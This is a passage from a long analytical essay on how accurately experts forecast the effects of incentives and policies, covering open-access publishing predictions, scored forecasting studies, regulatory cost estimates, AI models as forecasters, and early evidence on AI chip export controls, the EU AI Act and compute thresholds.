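Vague forecasts are hard to score consistently. Elsevier's phrase "potentially at the expense of quality" could describe a few bad papers or a million, and another judge could reasonably change several of the entries marked "partly". We also can't observe the same twenty years without author fees, so even when a forecast got the direction right, the change may have had another cause, such as the growth of research in China.

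Knowing the outcome also changes how people read an old prediction. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the result. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

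In one version, students who had not been told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that Britain had won gave it 57%. Across 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome always raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked other students who had been told the result to answer as if they did not know it, their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told.

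He also asked the students how relevant each sentence of the description was. Those who believed Britain had won gave much more weight to a line about officers who "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than those who believed the Gurkhas had won. We read Elsevier's evidence the same way. After more than 11,000 retractions at Hindawi, the sentence about output looks like the most important one in the document, but in 2004 it was one of many worries.

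Later studies suggest that this hindsight bias is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, so knowing the outcome explained about 3% of the variation in people's judgments. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants found a clear effect, and the other two found none. Those two may be the same experiment reported twice, since both also studied depressive symptoms and their results are worded almost identically. The later of these reports, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil. A bias of this size could make a vague warning seem shrewd in retrospect, but it would rarely make a wrong forecast look right.

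### Warnings made out of habit

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) gave another reason for caution. He found that opponents of the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state kept making three arguments. The perversity argument is that a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim. The futility argument is that it will change nothing important, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger something valuable that people have already won.

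Critics of open access made all three arguments. Their perversity argument was that a reform meant to save universities money would cost British ones more. Their futility argument was that journals would cost as much to run as before, because they would still need sales staff and have to send invoices. Elsevier made the jeopardy argument when it warned that author fees could undermine a public trust in science "established over hundreds of years".

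Someone who knew nothing about publishing could have produced objections like these from Hirschman's list. If opponents make them about every reform, some will come true by chance, so a correct warning may reflect habit rather than insight. But someone objecting out of habit could usually guess only the direction of an effect. They would not have known that the customers for bad journals would be academics who cared more about having a publication than about its reputation. Getting the mechanism and party right is therefore better evidence of foresight than getting the direction right. Of the fifteen predictions, only the Royal Society's about authors without grants and the committee's about low-quality journals are right on direction, mechanism and party.

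Hirschman also thought that perverse outcomes were much rarer than critics claimed. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, he said, but they are unlikely to increase total fatal accidents. More often, a side effect cancels only part of a reform's benefit. When he studied the historical record of a 1936 Colombian land reform, he found that it had done a good deal of good, though by most local accounts it had only led landowners to evict their tenants.

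He noted that reformers use the same arguments when they are out of power. Some of the harshest later judgments of open access came from people who had supported it.

### What supporters concluded later

Leslie Chan, who signed the Budapest declaration, became interested in access to research as a doctoral student in Toronto in the late 1980s. He needed research from Asia and Africa, but most of it had appeared in journals his library did not buy. He hoped open access would let knowledge flow in both directions between rich and poor countries. In *Confessions of an Open Access Advocate*, an interview published by Hillyer and Okune, he admits he gave a lot of advice that "turned out to be bad". Fees now keep researchers at poorer institutions from publishing, and he had not imagined how easily the established publishers would take over the reform.

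Chan also recalls dismissing a warning that compulsory open access would help universities measure their staff's output. He now thinks the warning was correct. He dismissed another criticism, that open access was anti-feminist, because he did not understand it. He had no journals to sell, so his case suggests that people also miss side effects when a warning comes from outside their way of thinking.

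The journalist Richard Poynder, who had followed the movement for about seventeen years, discussed Chan's interview in 2017. He argued that advocates had helped the publishers by promoting author fees and accepting embargoes on free copies, and he admitted that he had made naive assumptions himself. Michael Eisen of PLOS called Poynder's claim that open access had delayed a revolution in publishing "ridiculous". According to The Scholarly Kitchen, in 2019 Poynder listed outcomes that advocates had failed to anticipate, including the publishers' ability to adapt, researchers' reluctance to self-archive and their continued attachment to impact factors.

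By 2023 Poynder had decided that the movement had failed. He told The Scholarly Kitchen that the movement had set out to solve the problems of access, cost and fairness, but had made little progress on the last two. He blamed advocates for never creating an organization to run it and for giving too little thought to who would pay.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed to Latin America, where open access had been established for decades. Another thought twenty years was too short a test, since the first gazettes appeared more than 150 years after Gutenberg's press. A third complained that critics were now judging the reform by access for authors, when librarians had wanted access for readers. Poynder is right that cost was part of the original case, and the Budapest FAQ promised savings. But the declaration defines open access by what readers can do, so free reading is the fairest test of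 its main aim.

The reform has done fairly well on that test. In early 2004 Elsevier put the open access share of articles below 1%, and the Royal Society put it at 5%. The *OA Dashboard* from STM, the publishers' trade association, counts 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025, half of them free to read. Publishers made the final version of 44% of the total free immediately, in gold or hybrid journals. Another 3% were free as copies in repositories, and 3% were free on publishers' websites without a clear and lasting open license.

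The paywalled literature has kept growing too. STM's *Uptake of Open Access (OA)* reports that the share of papers available only by subscription fell from 70% in 2014 to 54% in 2024. But the total number of papers grew by 53%, so the number behind paywalls still rose by 18%, while the number of free ones more than doubled. In 2023 Poynder suggested that open access might peak instead of becoming universal. He gave no date for a peak, and STM's figures show the free share still rising, from 46% in 2024 to 50% in 2025.

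## How accurate are experts when their forecasts of incentive effects are scored?

None of the fifteen publishing predictions came with a probability, and we know of them only because somebody kept the documents. Other researchers have avoided both weaknesses by asking many people for numerical forecasts before anyone knows the result, then scoring every answer, including those that would otherwise be forgotten. Most of these studies concern experiments that change one incentive and measure how people respond. A few concern political events, whole societies or regulated industries, which resemble scholarly publishing more closely.

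### How to score a forecast

Researchers mostly score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose a psychologist gives three published experiments chances of 80%, 60% and 30% of succeeding when someone repeats them. The first succeeds and the other two fail, so she was off by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The squares of these errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and their average, 0.16, is her score. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so she did better than guessing. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If she had given the second experiment 95% instead of 60%, her score would have worsened to 0.34.

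In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues published forecasts by 76 psychologists of whether 44 attempts to repeat experiments from leading journals would succeed. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, calculated that the psychologists' average Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They gave the typical experiment a 54% chance of success, but only about 32% succeeded. Someone who answered 32% every time would have scored about 0.22, although nobody knew that figure when the forecasts were made. The gap shows that knowing the base rate, the share of similar cases in which something happened, can improve forecasts more than knowledge of each case.

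When forecasters predict the size of an effect, researchers usually square the difference between the predicted and actual numbers instead. Neither score means much until we compare it with a simple rule's score on the same questions.

### Paying people to press keys

The best-known test of whether experts can predict the effects of payment is *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018). Almost 10,000 people recruited online spent ten minutes alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys, earning a point for each pair. Each person worked under one of 18 conditions. Some earned money for every 100 points, some earned it for the Red Cross, some were paid weeks later, and some got no money but learned how well others had done. DellaVigna and Pope then told 208 academics how three of the groups had performed (those paid nothing, one cent or ten cents per 100 points) and asked them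 to predict the average score of each of the other 15.

The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. It missed by 94 points, on scores of around 2,000, while the typical individual missed by 169. Averaging helps because people err in different directions, though it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If one expert forecasts 2,100 and another forecasts 1,900 when the true score is 2,020, they miss by 80 and 120, but their average misses by only 20.

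Academics who were senior, widely cited or specialists in the subject were no more accurate than the others. The academics predicted scores better than students and members of the public did, but were no better at ranking the conditions from least to most effective.

Some of the experts' mistakes came from knowing the literature. Psychologists have long argued that a very small payment can make people work less than no payment, because it replaces their own motivation. A sizeable share of the experts expected this. The companion paper, *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), reports that it did not happen and that money worked largely as expected. The experts also predicted that delaying payment by two weeks would reduce effort by 71 points, but it reduced it by 25.

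Bowen compared the individual experts with a rule that uses no psychology. The rule draws straight lines between the three results the experts already had to predict how hard people will work at any other rate of pay. The experts and the rule did equally well. A version of the rule that assumed people work as hard for the Red Cross as for themselves did somewhat better than the experts, though the difference could be due to chance. The average of the 208 experts' forecasts was much more accurate than a single expert's forecast or the original rule.

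### Small programs and large expectations

Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 53 four-week programs to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The programs combined text messages, emails and tiny rewards, and a comparison group got none of them. About 45% of the programs measurably increased gym visits, by 9 to 27%. The most effective one paid a small bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Laypeople, public health professors and practitioners who design such programs all failed to predict which ones would work best.

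The experts may not have had a fair chance to show their accuracy. Collins (2022) points out in *Megastudy scepticism* that each judge rated only three programs, so each program got about 17 predictions from laypeople, nine from professors and five from practitioners. The experiment was also too small to rank the programs, so a mismatch between the predictions and the observed ranking doesn't show that the predictions were wrong. With around 1,000 members in each program, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between two programs was 0.32 visits a week, and even the best program added only 0.40.

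Collins also found that judges expected a reward of 725 shopping points, worth 52 cents, to work better than one of 300 points, worth $1.08, which he thought made no sense. The 725-point program did come out ahead, but by a margin that chance could explain, so these rankings support few conclusions.

The evidence that the judges were too optimistic is much stronger. Members without a program made about 1.5 visits a week. Practitioners expected the average program to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added roughly one every six weeks. Bowen's comparisons show the same tendency in four other studies.

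| What the experts predicted | Average forecast | Result | Forecast divided by result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from a program | 2.5 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from a text message | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Extra people per 100 who do what a government letter or message encourages | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Points of effort lost when pay comes two weeks late | 71 | 25 | 2.8 |
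| Share of published experiments that succeed when repeated | 54% | 32% | 1.7 |

In the first three studies, a forecast of no effect would have scored better than the experts' forecasts. For example, if the true effect is 1.6, a guess of 5 has a squared error of about 11.6, while a guess of zero has a squared error of only about 2.6. But the experts' forecasts could still have led to better decisions, because the letters worked and an official who expected no effect would not have sent them.

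The flu figure is also in dispute. According to Collins, the scientists in that study underestimated the average effect by about a quarter. Only 24 of them made predictions, so one or two very high guesses could have raised the average Bowen used. The scientists' forecasts had no correlation with the results, while those of laypeople, who saw all 22 messages side by side before predicting, had a correlation of 0.6. Neither group picked the most effective message, which told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

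One likely reason for the optimism is that journals prefer striking results. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who assembled the 126 government trials in the table, noted that similar trials in academic journals had reported an average effect of 8.7 percentage points. An expert who had read those journals and guessed 5 points was already discounting the published results heavily. Bowen suggests that judges also think about the message and forget everything else that affects whether someone goes to the gym that week.

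### A hundred experiments on one platform

These studies might be unusual, so the most useful evidence comes from a larger collection. The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers post experiments before they know the results, and anyone can forecast the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

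The forecasters again expected effects to be larger than they were. But their average forecast predicted quite well which projects would have larger effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but specialists in a field were no better than other academics. Some people were consistently accurate across unrelated studies.

People who were confident in their forecasts were less accurate, whereas the earlier key-pressing study found the opposite. The newer finding probably deserves more weight because it covers many more experiments. At a minimum, readers should not treat a forecaster's confidence as a reason to trust the forecast.

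The platform advises averaging the forecasts of even a small group, giving more weight to people with good records, and shrinking the result toward what similar programs have achieved. If past forecasts were three times too high, for example, a forecast of 6 percentage points becomes 2. The platform has grown to 150 studies and 76,313 predictions, and some of its newer surveys go beyond individual behavior. In one, forecasters predicted how much of a tax exemption on food in Papua New Guinea would reach shoppers through lower prices. Velterop's forecast was wrong on a similar question about whether sellers pass on a saving.

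Forecasters in these studies also predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* provides a small example, in which people predicted how psychologists' summaries of their research would treat conservatives and liberals. They correctly predicted that the summaries would describe conservatives more negatively than liberals and would more often try to explain conservatives' views. But they overestimated the first effect by about a third and the second by almost double.

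### Political events and social trends

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 82,000 forecasts made over two decades by 284 people who advised or commented on politics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts were little more accurate than if they had given every answer the same probability, and less accurate than simple formulas that projected recent trends. Those who explained everything with one big idea were less accurate than those who drew on many, and famous experts were less accurate than obscure ones.

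Tetlock's later work is more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015, he and Barbara Mellers ran a team in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, where forecasts were graded with Brier scores. They found that about 2% of their volunteers stayed well ahead of the rest year after year, and that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by about 10%. But most of the questions closed within a year, while the forecasts in the open access debate took ten or twenty years to resolve.

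There is little evidence on forecasts over periods that long. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted which countries would get nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but specialists in border disputes had no such advantage in their own field. Long-range expertise seems to exist but varies by subject, and nobody has tested it on journal prices.

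The Forecasting Collaborative, a group of social scientists that Igor Grossmann organized, tested forecasts of trends instead of events (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). In 2020 it gave 86 teams more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The teams predicted each month of the following year. Six months later, 120 teams made new forecasts with newer data.

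To compare such different measures, the organizers divided each team's average error by the measure's typical past monthly change. If support for a party usually moves by one point a month and a team misses by two points, its score is 2. In the first round, the average score was above 1 for nine of the 12 measures. This is a strict standard, though, because it compares errors in forecasts for a pandemic year with monthly changes in calmer times.

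The organizers also made fairer comparisons, using three simple rules: repeat the historical average, assume random monthly changes, or extend a straight line. The scientists clearly beat all three on one of the 12 measures in the first round and on five in the second. Overall, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public, though they did better on four measures. Teams did better if they had published on the topic, used simple models and relied on past data. Only one of the top teams from the first round was also among the winners of the second, so winning once did little to predict winning again.

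### What regulations were supposed to cost

In all of these studies, the forecasters knew they would be scored. US government agencies have made forecasts under more ordinary conditions for decades, because the law requires them to estimate what each major regulation will cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared such estimates with later studies of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. It counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 25% of the result or the result fell inside the agency's own margin of error.

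| Estimate | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or exposure the rule would prevent | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of preventing each unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The agencies overestimated total cost six times as often as they underestimated it. This gives little support to the view that regulators understate costs to get their rules approved.

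The agencies erred most consistently on the eight rules that let firms choose how to comply, for instance by trading permits, and overestimated the costs of seven of them. A 1990 law let power plants trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions went as high as $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit for a ton sold for about $150. Engineers had found that old boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulfur coal, while analysts had assumed 5%. Exhaust-cleaning equipment removed about 95% of the sulfur instead of 80 to 85%. Railroad deregulation, which was unrelated to the law, would have reduced emissions anyway.

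Chemists also surprised forecasters when governments phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1986 nobody had a commercial method for making one substitute, HFC-134a, but from 1991 it was in the air conditioners of most new American cars. The government had spent two years developing the rule, and manufacturers used the time to look for substitutes. If the rule had taken effect immediately, the early cost estimate might have been about right. So a forecast of what firms will pay depends on how long they have to prepare.

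Some rules were cheap because companies did less than regulators expected. The US workplace safety agency expected smelters to install equipment that would clean lead from the air, but they mostly gave their workers protective gear instead, and the air stayed heavily contaminated for years. Coke plants spent far less than predicted on a 1976 rule, mainly because many did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues note that in such cases the lower cost to society came with smaller benefits.

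They also use an invented example to show how one cost forecast can be too high, too low and correct at once, depending on the measure. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each and cut their emissions from 100 units each to 25. That comes to $20 million for 7,500 units, or about $2,700 a unit. In fact, 200 plants spend $100,000 each and cut their emissions from 50 units each to 25. The total is still $20 million and the cost per plant is half the forecast, but the cost per unit is $4,000, 50% above the forecast. The word "costs" in the Budapest FAQ was ambiguous in the same way.

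The 25 rules are not a random sample, because a rule could be included only if someone had studied its costs afterwards. Few agencies have a reason to do such studies, and economists especially like to study tradable permits. Harrington and colleagues also left out the rule requiring an extra brake light on American cars, which was neither an environmental nor a workplace rule and cost about twice the forecast. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), by economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency and elsewhere, covers studies of 13 of that agency's major rules. Most of these studies looked at how firms actually complied, which is more useful than a total cost for learning what the forecasters missed.

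### AI systems as forecasters

AI models can make thousands of forecasts for a few dollars, so several teams have tested how accurate they are. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. GPT-4 did just as well on unpublished experiments, which suggests it was not simply repeating results from its training data. Like people, it overestimated the size of the effects. It was also noticeably less accurate on large field experiments, which measured people's behavior rather than their survey answers.

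Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and 171 human experts two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, one real and one with a changed result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing test that scores people and models on the same questions about events in the news. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, equivalent to always giving a 68% chance to whatever then happens. The most accurate human forecasters scored 0.081, equivalent to always giving it a 72% chance. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, and far stronger models have appeared since that projection.

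None of these tests asked a model what companies would invent to get around a new rule. A model trained on writing about publishing might list possibilities that a committee would miss, such as unsupervised guest editors. But its training data would also cover Hindawi, so it could be recalling that case rather than predicting it. A fair test of its foresight would have to use a rule whose effects nobody has seen yet.

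### Experiments and markets

Participants in the key-pressing experiment could only change their speed or stop. They could not sell key presses to each other, which is roughly what paper mills did with papers in publishing. The experimenters fixed the task, the time and the rate of pay, so participants could not renegotiate them. Publishers, however, responded to author fees by changing their product, offering journals that did not judge a paper's importance, special issues, and contracts that combined reading with publishing.

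Experiments on whole markets are rare for practical reasons. In *A guide to megastudies*, Duckworth and Milkman (2022) acknowledge that researchers can randomly assign messages and small rewards much more easily than laws. So most of the careful scoring of forecasts has concerned messages and small rewards, which give people the fewest ways to adapt.

Experts will probably overestimate the effects of policies of that kind too. If a university emails researchers a reminder to post free copies of their papers, we should expect a small effect, probably smaller than the librarian expects. But we shouldn't shrink every forecast about a market in the same way, because a side effect that depends on new companies may be close to zero for ten years and then grow very fast, as paper mills did. Regulators' experience also shows that adaptation can cause errors in either direction. Firms may find a cheaper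 way to achieve a rule's purpose, which makes its cost lower than forecast, or a cheaper way to avoid the rule, which makes its benefit lower than forecast.

Averaging should help in markets too, as long as the forecasters make different mistakes. It would have brought Elsevier's and the Budapest signers' cost estimates closer to the truth, since one was too high and the other too low. But averaging doesn't correct an omission that all the forecasters share, and hardly anyone in 2004 expected subscription publishers to adopt author fees on a large scale.

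Simple rules work best while conditions stay the same. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* checked predictions Finnish drug experts made between 2009 and 2011. The experts found it easier to predict that existing trends, such as rising drug use, would continue than which kinds of drugs would become popular. The addiction care system, where the outcome depended on officials' decisions, moved in the opposite direction from their forecast. A steady trend can also break suddenly, as growth in arXiv submissions did after 2024.

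The regulatory record is the best guide to what firms will spend to comply with a rule. It is a much weaker guide to side effects, because Harrington and colleagues left indirect costs out of their comparison. They could not find reliable figures for those costs from either before or after the rules took effect.

### How the publishing forecasts compare

By these standards, the people who argued about open access were about as accurate as other experts. Of their fourteen predictions that events have tested, six were right about direction and six were partly right. In the gym study, someone who guessed that every program would help would have been right about 52 of 53, based on the measured averages. But that question was easier, since few people would exercise less because of an encouraging text message. On Tetlock's questions with three possible answers, experts did little better than the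 one in three expected by chance. The publishing forecasters seem to have done better than that, but we can't say how much better, because later writers chose which of their predictions to mention.

Only three of the fifteen predictions gave a number or scale for the size of an effect that can be checked against what happened, and one of them, Wellcome's, was right. Harrington and colleagues could check the agencies' estimates of total cost for 19 rules, and five were accurate. Wellcome's estimate would also count as accurate by their standard, because it is within 25% of the typical gold fee after adjusting for inflation. The samples are too small to show whether the two success rates differ, but both suggest that an expert's numerical estimate is more likely to be wrong than right, even with a 25% margin.

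Elsevier overestimated the cost of an article, as industries tend to do with the costs of rules they dislike. A 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, cited by Harrington and colleagues, found that the US environmental agency usually overestimated how much firms would have to invest in pollution control, and that industry overestimated it by somewhat more. Velterop expected his reform to work better than it did, as behavioral scientists do with their programs. If we knew only what supporters and opponents said about a proposed reform, we could reasonably discount both the benefits and the costs they predicted.

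The scored studies provide no base rate for the forecasts that matter most here, which are about who else will respond to an incentive and what new businesses will grow up around it. The academics in the key-pressing study gave 15 numerical forecasts, but nobody asked them about either of these effects. The Commons committee made a forecast of this kind when it foresaw predatory journals. Only two of the fifteen publishing predictions were right about all three of direction, mechanism and party, and no published scores show whether that is a good result.

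## Which predictions about AI policy can already be checked?

Few AI policies are old enough to show how companies respond to them, but people have made dated predictions about at least four. The US began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, three years after proposing it. The EU and American governments have written rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one a year later. Author fees took about fifteen years to seriously harm peer review, so a side effect that has not appeared by December 2026 may still appear later.

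### Chip exports to China

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. A US rule of October 7, 2022 barred sales of the most powerful of these chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis published that month by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the objection critics had raised since the government disclosed part of the plan a month before the rule. They argued that Chinese chip designers could not grow enough to catch up with Nvidia because they could not win customers from it, and that a ban would send them the money Nvidia had been earning in China. The critics predicted that Chinese AI companies would suffer at first but that China would end up with a stronger chip industry.

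CSIS accepted this reasoning but thought the full set of rules would prevent that result. The rules also cut Chinese designers off from American design software, from foreign factories that could make their chips, and from the machines and parts needed to build advanced factories in China.

Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, agreed that China would try harder to do without foreign technology. But they argued that "China cannot will its way to autarky", because money alone could not supply the skills and equipment it lacked. They described the main aim of the equipment rules as stopping Chinese processor production short of the 14 to 16 nanometer generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips).

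Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sided with the critics in May 2023. He said in an interview that if China could not buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves", and he expected "enormous damage to American companies" (Washington Examiner, *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says*). Like Elsevier in 2004, he knew the business well and stood to lose from the policy.

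The US attempt to stop Chinese chip factories from advancing failed within a year. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produced a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War*, found that the US had been surprisingly generous with licenses for chipmaking equipment, and that China had made little headway in replacing American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The processor is therefore more a sign of loose enforcement than of Chinese self-reliance.

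The critics did better on chip sales. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia accounted for 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, and *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate of 55% for 2025. The estimates come from different analysts, but a drop this large is probably real. Beijing caused some of it by urging companies to buy Chinese chips. In early November 2026 it was also withholding approval for a shipment of about 600,000 Nvidia processors. Chinese factories still cannot meet demand. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips.

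Chinese AI models are still behind the best American ones, but not far behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025 (range: four to 14). CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In November, Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, estimated an American lead of six to nine months, although the US had roughly seven times as much computing capacity. These three estimates suggest a fairly steady gap, although headlines such as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describe China as closing it.

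A steady gap fits both sides' forecasts, because China might have caught up without the controls or might have stayed seven months behind anyway.

In 2022, Rasser and Wolf noticed two ways around the rules. Chinese companies could use advanced computers in other countries, which the rules did not forbid, and researchers everywhere had reason to look for methods that needed less computing. Both turned out to matter. Overseas data centers came to supply about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese labs narrowing the gap through efficiency, though US agencies accused six of them of training on American models. Rasser and Wolf correctly identified who would adapt and how. But they raised these points to argue that the US would gain nothing by waiting,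 and they did not estimate how much either would weaken the policy.

On November 16, 2026, the US began requiring a license to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power from data centers abroad. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data center plans. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reported ten days later that chip companies were turning to Chinese suppliers. It is far too early to judge the rule's effects.

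Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, makes forecasts that people will be able to check. It estimates how many times more computing power the US will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use, under two American policies and two assumptions about Chinese chip production.

| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
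|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing from American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If policy doesn't affect Chinese production, strict controls leave a wider gap in both columns. Huang argues that strict controls cause the fast growth. If he is entirely right, the choice is between renting with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the gap is five times either way. Strict controls would then gain the US nothing by 2030, though they would still widen the gap in the meantime. The disagreement is therefore about how much the controls speed up Chinese factory expansion, which nobody has measured.

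### The EU AI Act

Supporters of the AI Act expected it to spread beyond Europe, as earlier EU privacy rules had. In a 2022 report, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast that this "Brussels effect" was likely for parts of the Act. They expected other governments to pass similar laws, and large American companies to find it cheaper to build one compliant product than a separate one for Europe. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted in the same year that the Act would have global influence but only a limited Brussels effect.

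Engler has been closer so far. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024 and Vietnam did so a year later, and both borrow the EU's idea of stricter duties for riskier systems. But Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Japan chose a law without penalties. The effect on companies is harder to see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. The signatories apply much the same safety policies worldwide, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Act was law.

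The critics' most precise forecast came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation. In July 2021 it predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It based this on a study for the European Commission that put the cost of compliance at up to 17% of what a company spends on an AI system. Researchers who had worked on that study objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only at companies without existing quality controls. The Commission expected 5 to 15% of systems to be high-risk. If high-risk systems account for 10% of AI spending, a 17% cost on them comes to 1.7% of the total, a tenth of what the think tank had assumed.

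The five years ended in July 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were not due to start until August, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Companies have therefore had little or no time to incur the predicted costs. The forecast was wrong about when the costs would arrive, and its estimate of their size remains untested. European AI companies attract far less investment than American ones, but they already did before 2021.

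Critics also warned that the AI Act would lead companies to withdraw products from the EU. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company might leave Europe if it could not comply, then said two days later that it had no plans to go. His first statement was at least partly a bargaining move, so it should not be scored as a forecast. Other companies did hold products back. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not offer its next model for images and text in the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there until spring 2025. But Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection law, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Anyone who predicted that the AI Act would keep products out of the EU was right that some would be missing, but mostly wrong about the cause.

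### Thresholds set by training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to identify them. Most have used training compute, the total number of calculations performed to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk, and California's law starts at 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before it could provide much evidence.

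Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training-compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, arguing that a developer can calculate compute cheaply and before release, and that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. They recommended using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, argued in July 2024 that the thresholds were shortsighted, because small models were overtaking much larger ones and developers could improve a model after its main training in ways that added little to the compute count. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related forecast when he vetoed California's first bill that September, warning that a law aimed at only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

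Readers can check these claims against Epoch AI's estimates for models released up to late 2025. A higher index score means a more capable model.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Index score | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 | No | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | Yes | Yes |
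| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 | No | No |

Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, scored 19 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. It also beat Grok 3, which used 83 times as much compute as Kimi. Hooker was therefore right about the direction and the mechanism. In less than three years, a model well under the EU's compute threshold surpassed GPT-4, the model lawmakers had in mind when they set the threshold.

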